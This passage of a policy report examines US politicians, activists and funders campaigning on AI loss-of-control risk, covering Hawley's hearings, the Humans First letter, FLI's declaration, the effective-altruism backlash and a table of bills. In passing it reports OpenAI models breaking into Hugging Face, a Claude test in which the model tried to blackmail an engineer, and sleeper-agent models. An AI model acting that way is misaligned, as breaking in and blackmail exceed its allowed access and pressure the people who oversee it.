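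Hawley's emphasis changed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. In September he opened an inquiry into OpenAI and asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" According to Kapko, a reporter at the cybersecurity site CyberScoop, Hawley drew on posts by people inside the industry. One was a researcher's viral claim that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Another came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Conservatives in the Engagious focus groups were unmoved when a script cited AI executives as authorities. Hawley instead presented the insiders' fears as something closer to a confession, which listeners can find damning even if they don't trust the insiders.

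The argument still reached Hawley partly through people with ties to effective altruism or the groups around it, since Hubinger had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Anthropic. The contact was direct by 30 September, when Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI. Three of the five witnesses came from organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Altman declined to attend, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

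Hawley concluded from the hearing that people should be able to sue AI companies, a view he had held since 2023. AI agents are a product, he said, and if one crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Liability works well when an accident leaves a victim who can sue, a court to hear the case and a company that can pay. It can also make a company more careful before anything goes wrong. But a company faces about the same penalty, bankruptcy, for a small accident that ruins it as for an irreversible catastrophe, so the threat of lawsuits gives it little extra reason to avoid the catastrophe.

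### Other Republicans

Few Republican members of Congress have talked about AI escaping control, and those who did so most directly were not the best-known populists. Neal Dunn of Florida raised it at the June 2025 House hearing on China where Mark Beall testified. Mowshowitz records that Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally for months before they start misbehaving. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nathaniel Moran of Texas and the Democrat Ted Lieu proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to a news report republished by Lieu's House office, the act would let federal officials order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines.

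Other members of Congress share the populists' complaints but not the fear that AI might stop doing what its owners wish. At the July 2023 hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee defended songwriters whose work AI could imitate and recalled the harm that social media had done to children. In 2025 she, Hawley and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia opposed a plan to block state AI laws for ten years. Greene had already voted for the budget bill that contained it, and afterwards called the provision "a poison pill". The Senate later removed it by 99 votes to 1. Roger Marshall of Kansas said he would support local bans on new data centres, and Jon Husted of Ohio backed a bill, which Trump said he would have signed, to make technology companies pay for the power plants they need, but neither position depends on a fear of losing control of AI.

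### Bannon, Allen, Beck and Kremer

Outside Congress, the clearest early description of AI acting on its own came from Joe Allen, a producer and editor for Bannon's podcast who writes about transhumanism. In a passage from his book *Dark Aeon* (2023), quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025), he listed skills at which an advanced AI would beat people, including deception, replication and acquiring resources. If such systems could rewrite their own code, he wrote, they "could replicate and mutate like bacteria in an irradiated Petri dish". The book came out two years before the *Statement on Superintelligence* and three before the Humans First letter, so neither campaign can have given him the idea. He may well have got it from books by safety researchers, who had been writing about the same skills for a decade, but that would not mean anyone had recruited him to repeat it.

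Bannon came close to the control argument in June 2025. He called Amodei, Musk and Altman horsemen of the apocalypse, said that they were talking about a "Big Bang" in AI, and demanded that someone stop it because "the most irresponsible people" were pursuing eternal life, money and power. Salon pointed out that he was also fighting Musk for influence over Trump, so attacking AI may have been a convenient way to continue the feud. Allen, who knows him well, told Salon that Bannon did not mean the horsemen literally but probably did mean it when he called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit. Bannon has since described AI as "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind". His clearest endorsement of the control argument remains his signature on the October 2025 statement, which FLI wrote.

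Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster, signed the same statement. He had already written about AI in *Dark Future* (2023), a book with Justin Haskins about elites who would use new technologies to control ordinary people. Hawley has the same fear. Blaze Media, the company Beck founded, has divided the conservative case against AI into a "material" side (water, electricity and jobs) and a "spiritual" side, which starts with the question of whether superintelligence would be a false god.

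Amy Kremer of Humans First joined the AI debate because of stories about chatbots and children. She told AFP that a ham sandwich bought on a New York street corner is more regulated than AI. That comparison supports testing AI for any kind of danger, but she has said little in public about machines that escape control.

Hawley and Bannon distrusted the industry long before safety groups sought them out, and nobody had to hire them to attack Google. But only Allen seems to have made the specific claim about control in his own words before a convener gave him a text.

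### The Humans First letter

Humans First sent Trump its letter on Friday 15 May 2026, and it became public the following Monday. Curi counted more than 60 signatories, all from the president's own side. The best known were Bannon, Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. Other signatories included the conservative activist Ryan Girdusky and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Miller also signed, as did Jason Van Beek of FLI, a safety group whose involvement was therefore public.

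Around three dozen signatories, about three in five, were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Most were local pastors, whom a Senate aide would not see as experts on AI, but each has a congregation that votes. Daniel Schiff, who co-directs a laboratory on AI governance at Purdue University, doubted that the letter would change much by itself. He thought the coalition was strong because it had money, could fund candidates and talk to church groups, and was testing its messages.

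The signatories wrote while the White House was undecided. Google, Microsoft, Musk's xAI and other companies had recently agreed to let the government examine their most advanced models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Trump had just discussed guardrails with Xi Jinping. The signatories asked him to make such testing compulsory and to require government approval as well, though Curi reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from approval. The signatories argued mostly from what people might do with AI, such as designing bioweapons.

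Bannon had been warning his listeners about lost jobs for more than a year, and the letter changed the subject. He told Curi that it "takes us next level". The break with Trump was limited, however. When he signed an order that relied on voluntary testing, Kremer's group, Humans First, praised the order but warned against trusting "Big Tech extremists", blaming the companies for Trump's decision. Kremer said of Trump, "I know his heart and soul is with the American people."

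### Sanders and Casar

Bernie Sanders has the same enemy as the populists and supports some of their remedies on data centres. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released a more powerful model, Astra, he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported the bill's unveiling on 23 September. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, a former labour organiser who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it with him.

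In the spring, Sanders had cited Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio while promoting a pause on data centres. The September bill addressed their warning more directly. It also went further than FLI's conditional prohibition, because its ban would be permanent.

Sanders cites scientists by name as the source of his warnings and brings them before his colleagues, as he did with Hinton at the private Senate briefing a week before the unveiling. Listeners can therefore judge Hinton instead of Sanders. Hawley quoted industry insiders to accuse their employers, whereas Sanders relies on his scientists as authorities, so his case persuades senators only as far as they trust those scientists.

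Casar's interest is easier to trace to an event. After the Hugging Face break-in, he led House Democrats in sending OpenAI 23 questions with an August deadline, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He and Sanders have long fought large companies over wages and power, so Republicans will probably see their bill as more of the same. Some Democrats disliked the approach too. In March, the Democratic senator Mark Warner called a moratorium on data centres "idiocy", arguing that China would move faster.

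### What such allies are worth

The most common doubt is whether a bill could get enough votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. In the autumn of 2026 the Democrats and the independents who sit with them held 47 seats, so a bill that all of them supported would have needed 13 Republicans. At Hawley's hearing on rogue AI, the other Republicans on his subcommittee mostly stayed closer to the president. Rick Scott of Florida returned repeatedly to the threat from the Chinese Communist Party, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must not fall behind China. The Republicans lost their Senate majority in the November elections, so a bill will need fewer of their votes from January, but a Democratic majority of 51 would still be nine votes short.

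Populists also have other priorities. After the elections, Hawley urged his colleagues to act in the six weeks before they lost the majority, and his proposals included a national moratorium on data centres. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) quotes the economist Matt Hasan, who warned that the senators who want data centres to pay their own costs are not the same ones who would halt construction. The coalition for testing dangerous models may be smaller than either group. Bannon said in June that anger about data centres and AI might be the country's number one issue, but very few voters in Jain's poll ranked AI among their top issues.

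Some safety researchers have a deeper objection, which they raised online after the National Conservatism conference. Conservatives there objected to mass unemployment, universal basic income, chatbots that flirt and companies that suppress right-wing opinions. The researchers argued that conservatives would drop most of these complaints if a model took their side in the culture war, and that a movement so loyal to Trump could abandon the cause if he told it to. Kremer's response to Trump's order gives that last fear some support. Supporters of the alliance replied that allies need to agree only on stopping the most dangerous systems, and can fight about everything else later.

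Another danger is that warnings about AI become identified with one faction. Republicans who side with Musk against Bannon, or with the party's donors against Hawley, could oppose testing because of who supports it. Democrats also have reasons for caution. Hawley's alliances with them on technology had weakened after he voted against certifying the 2020 election, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Those alliances recovered around the rogue AI hearing, where Democrats praised his call for liability.

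Staff of the software company AE Studio took a different approach in 2024, which they describe in *Making a conservative case for alignment*. Fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers they had surveyed called themselves conservative. They talked to Republican lawmakers and aides about American leadership and how little anyone understood the inner workings of AI models, and did not ask for a slowdown. They report that their listeners often became alarmed and proposed solutions themselves. They concluded that the cause needed "more genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)". This is the company's own account of meetings at which it also sought support for the kind of research it does, but it suggests that Republicans can be reached without quarreling with Silicon Valley.

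Defenders of the populist alliance reply that Hawley and Bannon are useful allies because they contradict their own president. The Next Web made this point about Hawley's inquiry, since until then the pressure on OpenAI had come mainly from Democrats and state law officers. Soon afterwards, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their evaluation bill, arguing that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts". Even so, Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election.

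Calvert's reasoning only partly supports the reply, because Hawley's attacks on AI companies are surprising from a Republican but predictable from a critic of technology companies. Suppose Hawley would attack AI companies over something 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. An attack should then raise the risk estimate of the legislator in the earlier example from 20% to only 27%.

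A warning from Hawley specifically about loss of control could tell a legislator more than his other criticisms of AI companies, because he can already attack them over jobs, electricity bills and children without a strange argument about machines. Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that the warning is true, and that Hawley would make it 40% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Hearing it should then raise the legislator's estimate to 50%. These numbers fit September 2025 best, when the subject was obscure and Hawley put his name to a bill on it. A year later, newspapers were covering rogue AI widely, and a politician who disliked the industry had an obvious reason to bring it up. If the 10% had risen to 30% by then, the same warning should raise the estimate only to 25%.

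It is unclear whether breaking with Trump on AI hurts a politician much. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist quoted by Politico, expected those who seized on the issue to reach voters beyond their own party. Hawley may be losing favor with the White House and making up for it with support elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a colleague could learn more from Dunn or Moran than from Bannon, because Dunn and Moran did not build their careers on fighting technology companies and have no obvious audience to please by talking about sleeper agents or kill switches. Their disadvantage is that few voters know who they are.

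## Who organised and paid for the new messengers

Dunn and Moran speak as members of Congress and have their own staff and public campaign accounts. Activists and pastors usually need someone else to book venues, draft the text and find other signatories. Opponents of AI regulation have asked who did this for the new messengers, and some of the connections they found are real.

### How Humans First began

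The most detailed account of the origins of Humans First comes from an opponent, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California and set up a companion lobbying organisation two months later. He put CAIS's income from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, at more than $12 million, and complained that the Humans First website mentioned none of this.

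Friendlier sources confirm the core of the story, though not the names on the incorporation papers. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser at Humans First, told NBC News for *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that CAIS had incubated the group and given it a loan, which it would repay once it had raised donations from individuals. An organiser also told a Spitfire News reporter about the incubation when she asked where the money came from. In January 2026, a guest list for a meeting in New Orleans still described Ornstein as working on "movement strategy" at CAIS. The $12 million is harder to check, but Politico had already reported $5.2 million by 2023, so later grants could account for the rest.

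Humans First went public at the end of February and held nine town halls in the first half of March. In Florida, Amy Kremer led a delegation to the office of the state's House speaker to demand a vote on Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill. At a Manhattan church on 17 March, the three organisers who spoke all came from the left, while Joe Allen, formerly of Steve Bannon's *War Room*, sat at the back. According to Spitfire News, the organisers suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone. Humans First had advertised the evening as the start of "a new movement", and Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society called the group a "new grassroots movement" when it announced its own town hall.

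About half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks shared Schachtel's criticism on X and called Humans First "a censorship power play". His post had more than 21 million views, while about 75 people were in the church for the meeting. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI models, shared the post and called the article "troubling".

A month after the meeting, Humans First relaunched as a conservative organisation under Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that the cross-party version had been "a great idea" in theory, but that left and right used different words and worked differently. Sacks's attack gave the group another reason to change, since he could dismiss it more easily with Democratic campaigners on its stage. The message changed too. The relaunch press release was about the "Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" and now wanted to build dangerous AI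 without restraint.

Kremer's denial that the group had taken Dustin Moskovitz's money is probably true in the narrow sense. She added that he had not given to CAIS for several years. But she was already running the group's conservative coalition in early March, and CAIS's loan was still outstanding on the 17th, so if the group and CAIS had separated before she joined, the separation was only weeks old. The loan also makes it impossible to tell whose money started the group, because CAIS, which once received millions from Moskovitz's foundation, could have lent other donors' money while using his for its own expenses.

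Humans First was close to astroturf at the end of February, when it presented itself as a movement of ordinary people although an organisation that few of its audience knew about had created it and lent it money. Organisers did disclose the connection when reporters asked. The term fitted less well by May, when Kremer led the group, said she was raising her own funds, and had recruited signatories whose loyalty to Trump nobody doubted. Outsiders cannot yet check the finances. An American nonprofit that began in 2026 will generally not file its first annual tax return until 2027, and even then it can usually keep its donors' names private.

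Schachtel's charge that the project's leaders targeted Allen for his conservative credentials is weaker. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," Allen told NBC News. His 2023 book supports him, since it described AI systems that deceive and replicate, and it came out long before Humans First existed. CAIS staff may well have recruited him to an organisation, but he already held his views on AI.

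### How FLI assembled the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was much more open about organising its next big statement after the one on superintelligence. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published on 4 March 2026, contains 33 principles, ranging from keeping humans in control of AI to protecting children from chatbots. According to FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition wrote the declaration in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans.

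Nguyen (2026) described that gathering for The Verge in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. Max Tegmark, FLI's president at the time of the superintelligence statement, invited about 90 people to a Marriott hotel, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. Allen had also attended an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but could not attend. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the agenda, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives 26 to 28 January.

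The agenda also has a guest list of 100 names, including 12 FLI staff and six people from the company that ran the event. About a quarter of those listed worked for FLI or another group concerned mainly with the dangers of advanced AI, such as CAIS, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or PauseAI US. There were fewer conservatives. The Heritage Foundation sent two people, the journal American Affairs sent its executive editor, and Allen came as *War Room*'s technology editor. Philip Reiner also attended, a few months before his Institute for Security and Technology surveyed security practitioners with FLI's support.

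Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim are not on the list, although FLI named all five in its announcement. They may have commented on drafts from a distance, as Weingarten did. If not, they endorsed a finished text, as signatories of open letters usually do. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of what they were willing to support than of what they would have written.

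The attendees seem to have agreed freely. Nguyen reports that even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of the 90 people there, and safety groups were too few to produce such a majority on their own. But Tegmark had chosen the guests and had presumably invited few people who thought AI companies should be left alone, so the result does not show what Americans in general think.

FLI deliberately kept the industry out. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, said companies tended to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. This was a reversal for FLI, whose 2017 principles for AI research Sam Altman and Musk had supported. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, still signed the Declaration later. According to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 908 people and 313 organisations had signed at its latest count.

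FLI has been open about the strategy. In the guest list, staff member Will Jones described his work with religious groups as a way to reach "influential avenues for change" and build support in both parties. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, boasted to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders on the same side. FLI's name was on the press release, the agenda and the preamble, so the Declaration does not fit the definition of astroturf, whatever one thinks of how FLI chose the guests.

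FLI's funding also supports its opponents' argument less than they suggest. Schachtel called FLI "another EA-funded entity". But the $1.9 million that Open Philanthropy gave it, according to the EA Forum, is less than a quarter of the up to $8 million that FLI planned to spend on an advertising campaign launched in five states in February 2026. Most of FLI's money must have come from elsewhere, above all from Vitalik Buterin. Schachtel also counted the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, among the signatories, but the signatory was the federation's separate Tech Institute. FLI had given The Verge the same wrong information, and both corrected it.

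By the autumn there was a permanent organisation, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which claims more than 50 member groups. Its co-founders include FLI's Anthony Aguirre and Frank McCourt, a billionaire who funds Project Liberty, his own campaign for a less centralised internet. McCourt has no known connection with effective altruism. Donors like him make it harder to attribute the whole field to one foundation.

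### Public First Action's money

Corporate money is a bigger problem for the claim of independence than old grants to FLI. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to raise support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The group already had ties to conservative politics, because the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart had founded it with the Democrat Brad Carson. But in February Anthropic had announced a $20 million gift to the group, enough to cover the whole project, though nothing public shows which donor's money paid for what.

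A conservative who appears in one of the project's advertisements may be sincere, but the organisation showing the advertisement has taken money from a company that will have to follow the rules it wants and may cope with them better than smaller rivals. Anthropic's gift to Carson's other group is also relevant to his signature on the March letter defending Anthropic against the Pentagon, because the title he signed with did not disclose the gift.

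Both sides of the dispute over regulation have corporate backers. Deseret News' *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026) reported that Public First and Leading the Future, a rival political group with OpenAI connections, had put more than $1.3 million into Utah's congressional primaries. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and a few of their executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the midterm elections. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it doesn't measure only spending against regulation. Bond and McDaniel's NPR report *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) treated the spending as a contest between parts of the industry with different ideas of the future.

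Humans First is not clearly on Anthropic's side of that contest. Its main campaign in March asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A group set up to help Anthropic would have had little reason to put it on the list. Opponents who describe Humans First and Public First as parts of one operation have to explain why Humans First campaigned against Anthropic, a donor to Public First.

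### The same charge, applied more widely

In November 2025 Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", an alleged plot whose cost he put at $1 billion, according to Fortune. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development, and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. By May 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, put the total at $5.9 billion over six years. It also accused the movement of hiring half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover".

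According to the Washington Examiner, the larger figure covers left-of-centre political causes, nonprofit grants, lobbying and money from undisclosed donors, most of which may have nothing to do with AI. Even Schachtel's $12 million for CAIS would be about 0.2% of it. The claim about lobbyists is more relevant, because many interests in Washington buy access by hiring people for their party connections. If true, it would show that the movement wanted Republicans to listen, but not that it paid Kremer or Bannon.

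Other conservative writers stretched the charge. In July, Curtis (2026) used *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* to extend it to opposition to data centres. That opposition had filled a gymnasium in Festus, Missouri, with people concerned about electricity bills and water.

The attacks became official messaging in September. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a warning that people viewed more than 170 million times. Within a week the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, Trump had called the danger a hoax, and the Pentagon had posted its slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology" that was "pretty dystopian", according to Scribner. In *Behind the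 Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already used the label against Anthropic, accusing it of "sanctimonious rhetoric" during their dispute over military uses of its models.

Conservative media concentrated on Anthropic too. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) questioned the independence of organisations that warn about AI. A day later, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) linked the company to effective altruism's most notorious donor. In late October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for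 a government-imposed slowdown.

The attacks on Anthropic have some basis. Scribner notes that Time found deep ties to effective altruism among its early staff and funders, though neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. But Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, so a link to the foundation predicts very little about what a company or person will say about AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left. That may matter more to Republican listeners because, in Lupia's terms, it gives them a reason to doubt that the speaker wants what they want.

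### Who was behind the September attacks

Tyler Johnston asked who was paying the people attacking AI safety. In Johnston (2026), *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and arguing that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. Posts in all nine categories rose sharply after Coxon resigned and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

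Much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts connected to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry. Johnston names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Alliance for the Future, the *All-In* podcast and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. He also found active critics with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismissed the fears as industry hype.

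Johnston is not neutral either. He runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies, and he concedes that well-funded groups are working hard to spread warnings about AI. His method also partly determined his findings, because he searched for accounts that were making these attacks and did not analyse accounts on the other side in the same way. The sudden rise does not prove coordination, because people who disagree with a warning will naturally respond in the week when it is being widely read.

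His finding about the industry connections is more reliable, since searching for phrases like "doomer cult" would not favour accounts that venture capitalists pay for. Like the congressional fellows whom Open Philanthropy funded in 2023, the attackers had a funder with an interest in the debate, but there is no proof that it gave them instructions. An attacker who thinks the fellows' funding discredits them should draw the same conclusion about funding from Andreessen Horowitz.

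### Who escaped the label

The September attacks are the best available test of whether outside messengers avoided the harm done by the effective altruism label, because opponents were then using it as freely as ever.

| Messenger | Closest known tie to effective altruism or its funders | How opponents used it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early staff and funders from the movement | Hegseth and conservative media attacked the company through it |
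| Jacob Coxon | Alleged membership of the movement's network before he joined the industry | Critics called his resignation part of a media strategy |
| Humans First | Set up and lent money by CAIS | Sacks and Schachtel called it a front |
| Joe Allen | Senior fellow at Humans First | Schachtel said organisers had targeted him |
| Bannon and Beck | Signed statements that FLI convened | Schachtel allowed that their views might be genuine |
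| Yoshua Bengio | Research money, including some for LawZero | No prominent attack |
| Hinton, Mullen | Signed FLI's 2025 statement | No prominent attack |

Coxon's case shows how much the effective-altruist label can damage a speaker's credibility, even when he gives up money to speak out. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, acknowledged that Coxon had resigned two months before his shares vested and that his fears seemed heartfelt. But Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, also argued that Coxon had feared such systems before he ever worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. If so, his warning was unsurprising. Legislators still have reason to believe he is sincere, because he gave up the shares, but they have less reason to conclude that something he saw inside the companies changed his mind.

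Schachtel himself distinguished Allen from the two broadcasters, Beck and Bannon. He wrote that the broadcasters were only signatories and had reached their conclusions through years of commentary on transhumanism. In his words, "The coalition's architects didn't build these views. They harvested them." Coming from an opponent, this is the strongest evidence that signing harms a messenger's credibility less than taking a job does. Schachtel still thought that Bannon's promotion of Humans First raised questions about undisclosed influence.

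Closeness to the movement does not fully explain who was attacked. Bengio's laboratory has taken money from Open Philanthropy and Kremer says she has taken none, yet she was the one who had to answer for Moskovitz. Opponents seem to have targeted people who were running campaigns or dominating the news, especially where Republican votes were at stake. Hinton briefed senators on 16 September, in the middle of the attacks, but Bernie Sanders had invited him, and most Republicans ignore Sanders. The retired officers had mostly spoken about Anthropic's contract or autonomous weapons, so opponents of the loss-of-control argument had little reason to attack them.

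Opponents did not necessarily answer the arguments of messengers who escaped the effective altruism label. The president dismissed Hinton along with everyone else by using the word "hoax", and did not mention Hinton's funding or reasons. Because the administration could target Coxon and Anthropic, it could discuss effective altruism for weeks without explaining why an admiral, a pope and two Turing laureates had signed or said similar things.

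### The case for real distance

Some people who fear that humans will lose control of AI want distance from effective altruism for reasons other than appearances. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are now too closely tied to the AI companies and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that CAIS launched in 2025.

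The complaint about closeness concerns money and jobs. Many effective altruists work for Anthropic or have friends who do, and employees' shares are valuable only if the company succeeds. A safety group that expects donations from people who hold those shares has a reason to prefer rules that Anthropic can accept to a ban on what it builds. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expected the company's sale of shares to bring effective altruism "billions and billions of dollars". Anthropic filed to go public the next month. Torres, a former sympathiser who now calls the movement a dangerous cult, goes too far in describing Anthropic as "basically an EA organization".

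The complaint about handing over the future is philosophical. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, wrote in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe filled with blissful machines and might risk human extinction to achieve it. A utilitarian of this kind wants as much well-being as possible, no matter who has it. If she values a future run by humans at 1 and a future full of contented machines at 100, she should prefer a 2% chance of the second, with extinction and nothing of value otherwise, to a guarantee of the first. Someone who reasons this way may work hard to make AI reliable and still not regard the loss of human control as the disaster that a bishop or a trade unionist would.

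Neither complaint applies to everyone in the movement. Effective altruists disagree about whether machines can have well-being, and many reject utilitarianism. Geoffrey Miller, who belongs to the movement, wants a worldwide halt. Many effective altruists took jobs at AI companies hoping to make the technology safer. Williams's argument is better read as one about whom to trust with decisions when people's interests and values differ. Lupia's listener asks the same question about a speaker.

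CAIS has a practical reason to publish such essays. After Sacks attacked Humans First in March, CAIS wrote on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". Any organisation in its position would have been tempted to say so that week. CAIS also used to receive grants from Open Philanthropy, and it can hardly erase that connection by disowning it. The essays are more informative than the post because they give reasons and will offend people in CAIS's own field.

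Opponents on the right, such as Sacks, treat the ties as evidence that effective altruists want to stop AI, while Williams and Torres think they show that effective altruists are too invested in AI to stop it. Critics on the left made a related complaint years earlier, when they told Politico that CAIS and similar groups were a "smokescreen" for the largest companies, which the groups denied. On Williams's reading, Weingarten, Kremer and the pastors who signed her letter may differ from the movement in that none of them depends on an AI company's success.

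## What the letters and bills actually ask for

Kremer and the pastors may not depend on any AI company's success, but independent messengers can still fail to convey part of the message. The evidence on this is good, because signatories and sponsors put their names to texts that anyone can compare. This section compares five letters or statements and five bills, dating from May 2023 to December 2026. Their drafters all had the most powerful AI models in mind, so the selection favours the safety groups. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, wrote that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some meant to help the industry grow.

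Three of the bills have not come up earlier in this report. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act at the start of December. In the same week Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. They had announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the table's source for most of what these three bills would do.

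| Text | Is loss of control named? | Does it rank above other harms? | Does the remedy address it? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's sentence, May 2023 | No, only extinction | Extinction is the only AI harm named | No remedy | Nobody |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Yes, in the paragraph beside the demand | No, one of several | Yes: no superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Nobody named |
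| *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Yes | Human control is the first of five headings | Yes: the same prohibition, off-switches, review before development | "Independent oversight", no body named |
| Humans First letter, May 2026 | Not in any passage the press quoted | No | Partly: testing and approval before release | Federal government, by executive order |
| Letter to the Senate, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, with other catastrophic risks | Partly: binding standards and independent evaluations | Federal government, with states free to go further |
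| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill, September 2025 | Yes, with a definition | First in a list, with no extra weight | Partly: testing, but no power to block a model that does badly | Energy Department |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders has cited the danger that AI could turn against humanity | Superintelligence is the main subject | Yes: a permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
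| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Yes, in the draft it grew out of | Catastrophic risk is the main subject | Partly: evaluations and power to block, no binding standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Schiff has named it | Schiff lists it with economic and security risks | Partly: no release without approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
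| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Covers human oversight and models' unintended actions | Frontier safety is the main subject | Yes: testing before internal use, power to block, limits on growth in capabilities | Commerce Department |

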